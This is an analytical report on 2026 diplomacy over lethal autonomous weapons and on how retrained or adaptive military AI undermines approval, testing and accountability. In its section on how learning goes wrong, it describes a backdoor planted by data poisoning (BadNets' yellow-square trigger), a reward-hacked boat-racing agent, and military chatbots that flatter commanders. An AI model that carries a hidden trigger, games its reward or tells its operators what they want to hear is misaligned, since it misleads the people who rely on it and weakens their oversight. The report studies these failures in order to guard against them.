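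According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report's new description of the weapons, in paragraph 25, covers weapons and components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator intervening. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its primary function.

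This prevents users from avoiding the rules by changing a weapon's settings. If Anduril's Altius drone can attack without an operator's final decision, it would fit the description whatever settings its users choose.

The group also argued over weapons that a person sends against several targets at once. The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", but the final text has "specific group of targets". Pakistan feared that an army could treat everyone who matched a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, as a "specific group", so that the description would not cover a weapon that chooses among them. OhmyNews concludes that the final wording still allows this.

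The chair reduced this danger by explaining that the phrase means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that decides what to attack within a class of targets still fits the description. A munition sent after any armoured vehicle in the square is therefore covered, while one sent after the formation that a scout drone has just seen may not be. But this explanation is in a meeting record, and a state that wants the looser reading can still cite the report's wording.

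#### Control and human judgement

The draft's "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". According to OhmyNews, the United States led the states that wanted "control" first, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported it. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep the original order. Egypt's delegate objected that control has meaning only if someone exercises judgement. He warned that if "control" came first, a state might claim to comply merely because it had fitted the machine with a safety device.

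One likely reason for the change is that the new order separates "human" from "control". The United States had refused the term "human control" in March, and in the final phrase "human" can be read as applying only to judgement. The campaign group Human Rights Watch nevertheless puts the two words back together in its summary, which says the report affirms that "human control and judgment" are required.

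The final text includes an extra sentence that Ireland and Norway pressed for over several days. Under it, however a state exercises control, human beings "need to exercise judgement" to determine which measures are required to comply with IHL, and they need to implement those measures. This answers much of Egypt's objection. A timer on the munition would not be enough by itself, because someone would have to judge that half an hour is short enough for that square on that day. One delegation that preferred the original paragraph told the group that it could accept the new one with Ireland's proposal, according to a United Nations transcript. It had wanted to keep the concept of human control to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law.

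The added sentence does not specify who must exercise the judgement or when, so a planner could exercise it hours before launch. It also does not require that person to know anything specific about the current version of the software.

The adjective "context-appropriate" may have been dropped from CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Türkiye on the evening of 4 September, Human Rights Watch afterwards, and the chair in his summary for the review conference's preparatory committee all described the requirement without it. A paraphrase can easily omit an adjective, so anyone who wants to rely on the word would need to check the document itself. The idea seems to remain either way, since "regardless of how control is exercised" implies that control can take different forms.

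#### The machine-learning measure

Measure C appears to have become paragraph 36(d). Türkiye stated its understanding that the paragraph does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. A state would have little reason to say this unless the paragraph restricted what a system may do to its own parameters.

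The threshold seems to have changed. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair explained that his draft now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He was discussing paragraph 37D, which looks like the same measure before the numbering moved by one. Lawyers usually call a change material if it could affect a decision. By that test, a munition straying 200 metres outside its square would be a material change if that took it into a village, even though the distance is small.

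Neither the chair nor Türkiye mentioned machine learning when they discussed the paragraph, so their remarks don't show whether the paragraph still refers to it. Anyone drafting a contract or a technical requirement should copy the measure from the adopted report, not the December draft.

#### What the group removed

The final report does not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. The December draft did not contain these words either, so they entered a later version and were then removed. Armenia was still welcoming a safeguard on reliability on 3 September, so the removal came very late. That day the chair, apparently referring to the same passage, acknowledged that some delegations did not think its terms were agreed in IHL or had a shared interpretation. He had tried to keep the terms by adding an explanation of what each one required.

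OhmyNews explains that the words were meant to ensure people could know in advance how a weapon will behave, count on it to behave the same way each time, reconstruct what happened after an accident, and find out why it chose a particular target. The author fears that without them nobody can be held responsible, but this goes too far because the report keeps provisions on responsibility and accountability. According to the chair, it also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly covers predictability. The loss of traceability is more serious for a weapon that receives new software every week, because an investigator who cannot establish which version was on board will struggle to explain what went wrong.

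Human Rights Watch lists further cuts and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text:

- The final version drops the references to design and development.
- It covers only IHL, where the drafts had covered all international law.
- It omits the reference to ethical considerations, which was part of measure A.

The loss of design and development weakens the case for treating the retraining team as part of the human involvement, but does not remove it entirely. The chair describes the report as containing measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and Türkiye's statement shows that paragraph 37 still includes legal reviews.

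The group also deleted a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair said he took it out because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He suggested that the paragraph might return in later negotiations. Germany, Austria, Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Belgium and Brazil formally expressed regret at the deletion.

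### What states and campaigners want

The United States accepts that people must remain responsible for lethal decisions but opposes a fixed standard of control. At the March 2026 session, its delegation proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, identifies three arguments that American delegates repeat: IHL already demands human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions; fixed standards would handicap armed forces whose enemies ignore them; and accountability already rests with people over the whole life of a weapon. Mako and Al-Thani add that, in the American view, a system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city.

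The phrase "good faith" is a particular problem for adaptive systems because it tests the commander's honesty and diligence. A commander who launches the munition with its sixth recogniser may have carefully studied the test results and sincerely believe them. If those results describe the first recogniser, good faith does not make the attack any more predictable. Mako and Al-Thani themselves think the American standard could become "more formal than substantive" without minimum rules for review, systems that are easier to explain and stricter control for high-risk functions.

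Russia also rejects new restrictions, though it does not share the American objection to the word "control". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting in September, records the Russian delegate calling human control an important element in complying with IHL, but saying that states should be left to decide on its forms and methods. He saw no convincing argument for preventive limits and claimed that these weapons could reduce the harm war does.

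At the same meeting, Austria warned against this outcome, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. It wanted humans always to remain in control of autonomous weapons. Its delegate said the September report was well below Austria's expectations, partly because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but he accepted it as a basis for negotiating a treaty. He thought another round of discussion without that aim would solve nothing.

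Türkiye joined the consensus on conditions that show how little the report may bind a reluctant state. It does not accept that the report creates legal obligations or new standards beyond existing IHL, and it reads "must" as referring to duties each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires legal reviews of new weapons, so it would conduct such reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. It also denies that the report requires constant direct control of a weapon or requires states to share source code and training data. Without the data or the code, another state would have little chance of checking what an update had changed.

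The ICRC wants binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could cover the munition if nobody tested its new recognisers, though states would have to agree on how much uncertainty to allow.

Human Rights Watch also supports a treaty. During the final session, it urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and singled out paragraph 36, on the human role, as one to keep. It criticized the final report but considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

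### The review conference of November 2026

The September report left the next step to the convention's review conference, which is held every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Four days earlier, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, a binding addition to the convention. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

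Support for binding rules had grown. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the figure was about 100 by November. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and because decisions required consensus, a majority could not override them.

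Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Delegates argued through the night over a few words, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Diplomats told InfoCom that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier forced the cancellation of some formal sessions.

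Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains one of the options (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. That would be new, because the September report prohibits certain kinds of use in general terms but does not sort particular weapons into those two groups.

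Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October. Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, which is one reason some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to move the talks elsewhere. Such a process might produce a treaty sooner, but the states that resisted in Geneva could stay out of it.

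Nakamitsu and the ICRC both have a case. The convention's members have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, not just discuss what one might contain. But the deadline applies only to the drafting, and the result will be subject to the same consensus rule that weakened the September report. Until at least 2028, an army that retrains its weapons will be bound only by existing law and national policy.

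### National and alliance rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. In May 2026 Mako and Al-Thani still treated the 2023 version as the foundation of US policy. Designers must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also design weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions, or else to stop or seek further input from the operator. This second requirement is close to the limits on duration and area in the GGE's measure B, but it governs design, and the US government can change it on its own.

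Mako and Al-Thani say the directive requires, in practice, that people be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. Their reading is stricter than the directive's own categories, which include weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input. An American commander could therefore use something like the invented munition if the Pentagon found the level of human judgement appropriate and the weapon passed the required tests and reviews.

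In early 2026 the Pentagon also had a dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company that wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". It then reached an agreement with OpenAI, a competitor, that referred to the human control already required by policy.

The dispute settled very little about human involvement, since it produced neither a definition of an appropriate level of judgement nor a new rule for retrained models. It did show that the Pentagon would resist a supplier's attempt to add its own limits and could turn to another company. An agreement that refers to existing policy gives less protection than a limit written into the contract if the policy can change while the contract runs.

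Britain has a broader rule, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 to put its 2022 policy on "context-appropriate human involvement" into practice. It covers AI across the ministry's work, from weapons to office software, and assigns responsibility for managing a system's risks throughout its life. It therefore applies to a retrained targeting program even if the program never controls a weapon.

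In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Three of the four words dropped from the GGE's report are in this list, and the United States, which pressed for changes to that report, had accepted all three as a NATO member. However, the principles are political commitments, and governments are often more cautious about the same words in a text that might become law.

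China has set out its position mainly at the UN. In September 2026 it supported further rule-making under the convention and a mandate that every state could accept, and it wanted human judgement to come before control. Its 2018 position paper for the GGE addressed adaptive systems more directly than most. The paper listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can terminate it once it has started, and that it can learn by interacting with its surroundings and expand its capabilities beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the description covers few, if any, weapons that armies would want to buy. The invented munition would fall outside it because people retrain the recogniser and the weapon does not learn on its own.

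### Which rules reach decision-support systems

Most of the diplomatic work concerns weapons that attack without an operator's intervention. A program such as Maven falls outside the GGE's description of such weapons as long as an officer actually decides whether to attack. The table lists the scope of each text.

| Text | Legal force | Does it reach decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| IHL | Binding | Yes, through the duties of the people who plan and carry out attacks |
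| GGE draft, December 2025 | None, a working draft | Not as such |
| GGE final report, September 2026 | No new obligations | Not as such, but possibly as part of a networked weapon |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Not if the software only advises |
| British JSP 936 | Binding within the Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes |

The change in paragraph 25 makes the entry for the September report uncertain. The old words "functionally integrated" suggested that a component belonged to a weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Aurel Sari, in his article for EJIL: Talk!, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. The new words, "operating together", are looser. In a network, one sensor may find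 a possible target, an analysis program may check it, and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination can change from one strike to the next.

The chair told the group that the new words mean the same as the old ones. Sari doubts this and notes that the emphasis on capability widens the description further. A program could count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to such an attack, even if its makers built it for analysis. States might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari thinks it unclear whether states intended this.

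His reading would be useful for adaptive software, since an army that retrains its analysis program can change which targets a weapon attacks without altering the weapon itself. But the boundary would be hard to apply, because a headquarters might not know in advance which programs would contribute to a particular strike. His reading would still exclude a program whose recommendations always go to a person. If that person approves them too quickly to weigh them, as Mako and Al-Thani say often happened with the Israeli targeting system Lavender in Gaza, the GGE's measures would offer no remedy, and the people harmed would have to rely on IHL.

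## Finding out how a system changes after approval

An army that approves a weapon or a decision aid relies on four things: testers have measured how often the system makes mistakes, legal reviewers have concluded that people can use it lawfully, operators have learned what to expect from it, and, if something goes wrong, investigators can find someone who understood what the system would do and is responsible for using it. A later change can undermine any of these. Which ones it undermines depends on how the change happens, so anyone judging an adaptive system has to find out what changes, when, and who or what changes it.

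### Questions that sort adaptive systems

A buyer can put these questions to a supplier, and an inspector can put them to an army:

- Do the model's parameters change after approval? If so, do engineers change them between missions, or does the system change them while it is running?
- Where do the new training data come from, and how closely do they match the place where the army will use the system next?
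- If the parameters stay the same, what else can alter the output? Possibilities include stored notes, written instructions and documents that the program looks up.
- Does the system respond to other systems that also change?

Retraining between missions is the best-documented kind of change. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, detects drones and missiles at low altitudes, where radar works less well. Its software identifies each type by sound. When a new type appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples for training, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The team then updates all the stations remotely.

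Maven changed faster. Its image recognition was trained on footage of the Middle East, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 it could not reliably identify Russian tanks in the snow. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described the failure in an interview broadcast alongside a Fresh Air film review, *'Sueño Perro' pulls from the unused scraps of Iñárritu's groundbreaking film* (2026). According to *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Americans gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight.

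Maven's trouble in the snow also illustrates tuning to one theatre, the region where a force fights. That tuning was a by-product of the available data, but the Pentagon has since tuned software to a theatre on purpose. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on a large set of data from the Indo-Pacific, mainly on Chinese warships. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. People told Manson that the armed forces would accept more errors at sea than in a city, because fewer civilians would be nearby. Software that is good enough for open water may therefore be unacceptable near a fishing port, even if nobody has changed its parameters.

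Britain may soon have to deal with this problem. In August 2026 it signed an agreement giving it access to a Ukrainian database for training AI models, and a defence source confirmed that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification, as Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. A model trained mostly on this data might identify Russian tanks well in Ukrainian fields, but British testers would still have to find out how it performs elsewhere.

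No public account documents a fielded weapon that learns during a mission by changing its own parameters. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning could perform tasks they had been trained for, but could not adapt to battlefield conditions without people to fine-tune them. West, Keene and colleagues, in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, favour much faster adaptation but call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". Advertisements for drones that "adapt in real time" can be confusing, because a drone that runs a frozen recogniser on live video reacts to what its camera picks up without learning from it.

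A system's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same. A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. Its answer depends on everything it receives, including standing instructions, the user's question, documents that other software has retrieved, and notes saved from earlier sessions. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can start a search or fill in a form. If someone edits one line of the instructions, or the agent saves a mistaken note, the agent may act differently the next day, and comparing its parameters would not reveal the change.

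The United States used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, inside Maven during the strikes on Iran in early 2026. According to Fresh Air, Claude helped to plan courses of action, match weapons to targets and speed up the steps before an officer signs off on a strike. Manson learned that people working on military chatbots were trying to add checks, such as one for a bias towards escalation, that run before an answer appears, though she had not seen them working herself. Such checks can change what a commander reads without any retraining. There seems to be no public information on whether military agents keep notes between sessions.

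Outdated data can be as dangerous as new instructions. On the first day of that war, a missile, probably American, hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed more than 165 people. The coordinates were more than ten years out of date. In March 2026 the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven was involved, so this is not a documented failure of AI. But a language model that draws on an outdated target list could repeat its errors, even if the model had done well in testing.

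Several systems adapting to each other remain, as far as anyone has published, a matter for laboratories. CSIS found that swarms of drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together did not yet exist in Ukraine. The closest published work concerns a person and a program. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planner and a decision aid that adjust to each other while they judge whether a cyberattack on an air-defence network would do disproportionate harm in a coastal city. In the simulation, the authority *U* that the person delegates to the program changes at the rate

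*k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*

where *T* is the person's trust, *S* is how far the two share a picture of the situation, and *σ* is the uncertainty of the surroundings. For the first half hour both improve and authority rises. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the program's authority. Authority drops abruptly, and the estimated military advantage of the attack turns negative.

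The starting values help explain why the correction comes so late. They give 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18. The last two products cancel out, so in this formula authority keeps growing as long as there is any trust at all, unless the shared picture gets worse than at the start or uncertainty increases. Maathuis and Cools chose these numbers themselves and tested no people, so the simulation demonstrates a possible mechanism but not how often real teams would fail this way.

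### What each change does to an approval

The table sets the five kinds of change against the four things on which approval rests.

| Kind of change | Test results | Legal review | What operators expect | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining between missions | Undermined: they describe an earlier version | Undermined if the new version makes different errors | Undermined: operators know the old version's habits | Mostly intact if a named person releases each version |
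| Tuning to one theatre | Intact in that theatre, undermined elsewhere | Undermined if the army moves the system to conditions the lawyers did not consider | Undermined when crews or systems move | Mostly intact: someone decided to move the system |
| Learning during a mission | Undermined: nobody has tested the version that attacks | Undermined: lawyers could examine only the starting version and the way it learns | Undermined: operators cannot know its current state | Undermined: nobody chose or knew of the change |
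| New memory or instructions, same parameters | Undermined: tests cover only the text used in testing | Undermined, often unnoticed, because the model is officially the same | Undermined: two headquarters may get different answers to one question | Partly undermined unless the army records who wrote or saved what |
| Systems adapting to each other | Undermined: tests of each system alone miss their joint behaviour | Undermined if lawyers review one weapon at a time | Undermined: operators cannot tell which system caused a surprise | Undermined: each commander controls only a part |

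Changes to memory and instructions are the easiest to miss. An army that rechecks a system only when engineers release a new model would not recheck it when a staff officer rewrites the agent's instructions. Theatre tuning is also easy to miss, because the software stays the same and the relevant change is an order to send it somewhere else.

### How learning goes wrong

Researchers have demonstrated several ways in which training can do harm, using simple civilian tasks where they could measure the damage.

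Training a network on new tasks can make it worse at old ones. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two, while testing it on both sets. According to a 1999 review by Robert French, correct answers to the old problems fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds of new training. By the fifteenth round, the network got none of them right. The same parameters produce the answers to both sets, and the new training adjusted them only to reduce errors on the new problems.

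The team that retrains the invented munition could cause the same fault by training it further on only this week's pictures of snow-covered tanks. The recogniser might then do worse on tanks in a green field, or on the ambulances that an earlier version had learned to score low. Training on old and new pictures together largely avoids this, but it takes longer and requires the team to keep the old pictures, so a team in a hurry may be tempted to leave them out. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets because these run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain.

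An enemy can also tamper with the training data, an attack called poisoning. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University demonstrated this on American traffic signs in *BadNets* (2017). They pasted a yellow square the size of a sticky note onto pictures of stop signs, labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs, and added them to the training set. The resulting network classified about 90% of ordinary pictures correctly, roughly as many as a network trained on clean data, but it mistook about 90% of stop signs bearing the yellow square for speed-limit signs. A real sticky note on a stop sign near their office had the same effect.

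This network would have looked sound to anyone who approved it on ordinary test results, because a test set without yellow squares cannot reveal the fault. ARI, a policy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, warns that operators could not notice such corruption during use either. Russia could plausibly corrupt training data, since some Ukrainian companies collect pictures from social media, where it could post its own. Honest labelling mistakes are probably more common. In Euromaidan Press's *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, an AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that the quality of the data and labels mattered far more than that of the model.

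The third danger is a badly specified goal. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, written in 2016 by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program they trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points because they assumed that a high score meant a good race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and none directly for finishing. The program ended up circling in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

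A military decision aid could go wrong in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose engineers retrain it each month to propose more of the targets that officers approved and fewer of those they rejected. The army wants correct identification, but approval is easier to measure. If tired officers approve whatever resembles yesterday's targets, the program will propose more targets like them, and its approval rate will rise whether or not its accuracy does. Chatbots already have a related weakness. An adviser to US Central Command told Manson that they tend to agree with the person asking, so a commander who asks whether launching a missile is a good idea may get encouragement.

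### The cost of freezing a model

Enemies keep changing how they fight, so an army that responded to these failures by never changing an approved system would keep its paperwork valid but leave the system unable to adapt. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* notes that Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles. Both sides also put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. West and colleagues cite an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes, because nothing in its training data moved like that. Retraining could have stopped these tricks from working again, whereas a detector that was never updated would have stayed vulnerable to them.

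A frozen model usually becomes outdated without any warning. ARI stresses that a recogniser may give confident but wrong answers in unfamiliar surroundings. It also quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's point that enemies can manipulate a system whose behaviour they can predict. Predictability makes a weapon easier to approve but therefore also has a military disadvantage.

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that useful updates take days or weeks. The one-week figure for Zvook covers only data collection, and CEPA says the wider innovation cycle at the front takes months, or sometimes weeks. Maven was retrained overnight, but this was at the start of an invasion, with Microsoft and Amazon on call, and the software passed its findings to human analysts. Ukraine can keep up this pace partly because, as Euromaidan Press reports, it has more than 9,000 drones in the air collecting many terabytes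 of footage every day. Few armies at peace have a comparable supply of footage.

West and colleagues want Australia to be able to produce, check and distribute an update within 24 to 72 hours, though they acknowledge that it has neither the teams nor the approval process to do so. They point out that electronic-warfare units already do something like this when they send aircraft new files describing enemy radars. This shows that an armed force can organise rapid updates, but an engineer can read a file of radar signals line by line, which isn't possible with a neural network.

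The case for speed also depends on what a mistake would do. CSIS reports a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, whose false alarms mostly waste an air-defence crew's time. The same rate in the invented munition's recogniser could lead to an attack on a tractor. The Ukrainian evidence is therefore a good argument against a year-long approval process, but it only weakly supports putting a new recogniser on a weapon within a day.

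### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think learning machines raise a problem that no update schedule can solve. Andreas Matthias named it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it works and can control it. When an ordinary machine fails, we blame the manufacturer if the operator followed the manual, and the operator otherwise. This does not work for a machine that keeps learning, because its makers cannot predict what it will learn and its operators cannot control it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed, so society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept the gap.

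Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft under the control of an AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. He then considers who could answer for it:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and it has learned from experience since they finished their work.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, but the more freely it chooses its targets, the less the commander's orders explain what it did.
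- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would make no sense.

Sparrow thinks that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death. If nobody can be responsible for the deaths a weapon causes, he argues, using it is wrong even if it makes few mistakes.

One reply draws on command responsibility, the doctrine in international criminal law that commanders can be guilty because of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. They need not have ordered the crime or known exactly what a particular soldier would do. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argues that armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command, and that commanders and developers can share responsibility for autonomous weapons in the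 same way. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably can be held responsible for that choice.

The reply has a legal weakness, because command responsibility presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one without intentions. Courts would have to extend the doctrine, or prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly with using a weapon recklessly. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign statement to the expert group, welcomed the UN draft's sentence that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". That sentence rules out only the machine among Sparrow's candidates and leaves open which person should bear responsibility.

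Still, the reply is convincing for retraining between missions. Somebody can test the new version before launch, and the commander can ask for the results. If the commander did not ask, or a superior skipped the tests to save time, "should have known" describes the failure well. The same is true when an army moves a system out of the theatre engineers tuned it for. For memory and instructions, the reply works only if the army logs every change, since otherwise the commander may have had no way to know that they had changed.

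The argument that a commander should have known how a weapon would behave is much weaker when the weapon learns during a mission. The commander can still answer for the decision to use it, but can't be expected to know what it would learn an hour later if no amount of checking could have revealed it. The argument may fail altogether when systems adapt to each other, because two allied commanders might each have tested their own system properly but have no authority over each other's and no control over the enemy's.

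The gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe is therefore widest for weapons that nobody is publicly known to have fielded. With the retrained systems that armies use, people could usually have known what had changed. Whether they did know depends on how the army organises its updates, which is easier to fix than a problem inherent in learning machines.

### When a change is "significant"

Nobody proposes a full legal review every time a file changes, so every set of rules needs a threshold for which changes require one. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS used the word "significantly" as that threshold. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at a consultation the following month were uneasy about the word in the passage on machine learning. A few also wanted the text to require new training and technical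 support whenever developers modify an AI system, since such systems change continuously.

A useful test of an updated system is whether it makes different mistakes from the previous version about people and objects that the law protects. This is also the most expensive test, because it requires many pictures of rare cases such as armoured ambulances. Average accuracy is a less useful measure, since the poisoned traffic-sign network would have passed on it. The amount of change inside the software is less useful still, because retraining may shift millions of parameters and barely affect behaviour, while one new sentence in an agent's instructions may alter every recommendation.

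West and colleagues suggest that authorities approve boundaries in advance, such as permitted types of model and ranges for the mission parameters. Units in the field could then make changes within those boundaries without repeating the whole approval process, which would save a great deal of time. But any change within the boundaries would be treated as minor, whatever its effect, because boundaries of this sort only limit what engineers may alter. A recogniser of a permitted type, retrained on badly labelled pictures, could stay within them and still cause the system to attack ambulances.

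Small changes can also add up. Suppose the approved version of the munition's recogniser mistakes 2 in 100 armoured ambulances for legitimate targets, and each weekly update raises the error rate by half a percentage point. No single update looks significant, but after 20 weeks the figure is 12 in 100. An army would notice this only if it compared each version with the one it originally approved, not just with last week's.

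Retraining crews after every modification, as the observers demand, would keep such drift from going unnoticed. But with weekly updates, crews would be retrained 52 times a year and would soon stop paying attention. A high threshold for retraining avoids that, but it lets the army that wants the update decide whether the change matters. The expert group has not yet agreed on who should make that decision or by what measure.

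## Setting limits on what the system may do

Bounded autonomy consists of restrictions on how much harm a bad update could do. An army can impose them even when it is unsure how an update will behave. Writing a limit into an order is easy, but it is harder to work out what would stop the weapon at that limit and whether that safeguard would still work after the software has changed.

### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

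SIPRI and the ICRC jointly developed a scheme for choosing limits, which Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) set out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They sort the ways of compensating for an autonomous weapon's unpredictability into three types of control:

- controls on the weapon, which restrict its target types, its area and time of operation and the size of its effects, and make it shut down if something goes wrong
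- controls on the environment, which keep civilians out of the area or confine the weapon to places where there are none
- controls through human-machine interaction, which let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

Together, the controls should give the user reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in that place. The scheme draws partly on a workshop in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. No single mix of controls suited every mission, though Boulanin and colleagues expect most missions to need all three types.

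The army with the invented munition can do little to control the surroundings. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and keep civilian ships out, and an army can put up barriers and warning signs on land, but nobody can fence off 25 square kilometres of contested ground for half an hour. Supervision is also difficult, because it requires a radio link that the enemy will try to jam, and many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one additional safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people.

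That leaves most of the control to the limits on the weapon itself. Boulanin and colleagues think an army might do without live supervision of a weapon that attacks objects and not people, but only in some narrow circumstances where the other two types of control make it sufficiently certain that the weapon puts no protected person at risk. The munition would seldom meet this condition, because the army has no control over who enters the square.

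### What enforces each limit

The commander's order might limit the munition to armoured vehicles, a specified square, 30 minutes and one attack. These four limits depend on very different things, though they look equally firm in the order.

The timer is an *externally enforced limit*, which holds whatever the learned model outputs. A clock disarms the warhead after 30 minutes, whether the recogniser has just scored a tractor at 0.2 or at 0.99. "Armoured vehicles only" is a *model-dependent limit*, which holds only if the learned model classifies the target correctly. Nothing else on board can distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor, so in practice this line of the order means "whatever the current recogniser scores above the threshold". When the rear base loads a new version of the recogniser, it replaces the component that enforces this limit, even though the wording of the order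 stays the same. The update therefore invalidates earlier tests of the target-type limit, but not those of the timer.

Time is the easiest thing to limit externally because a clock needs no outside signal. It is safer to start the clock at launch than on arrival in the square, because a navigation fault could prevent an arrival-based clock from ever starting. The timer also needs its own circuit, or at least memory that the rest of the software cannot write to. Even if the timer works perfectly, the surroundings can change before time runs out. A bus can drive into the square in the fifth minute, and Boulanin and colleagues point out that the longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that civilians will arrive or soldiers will surrender.

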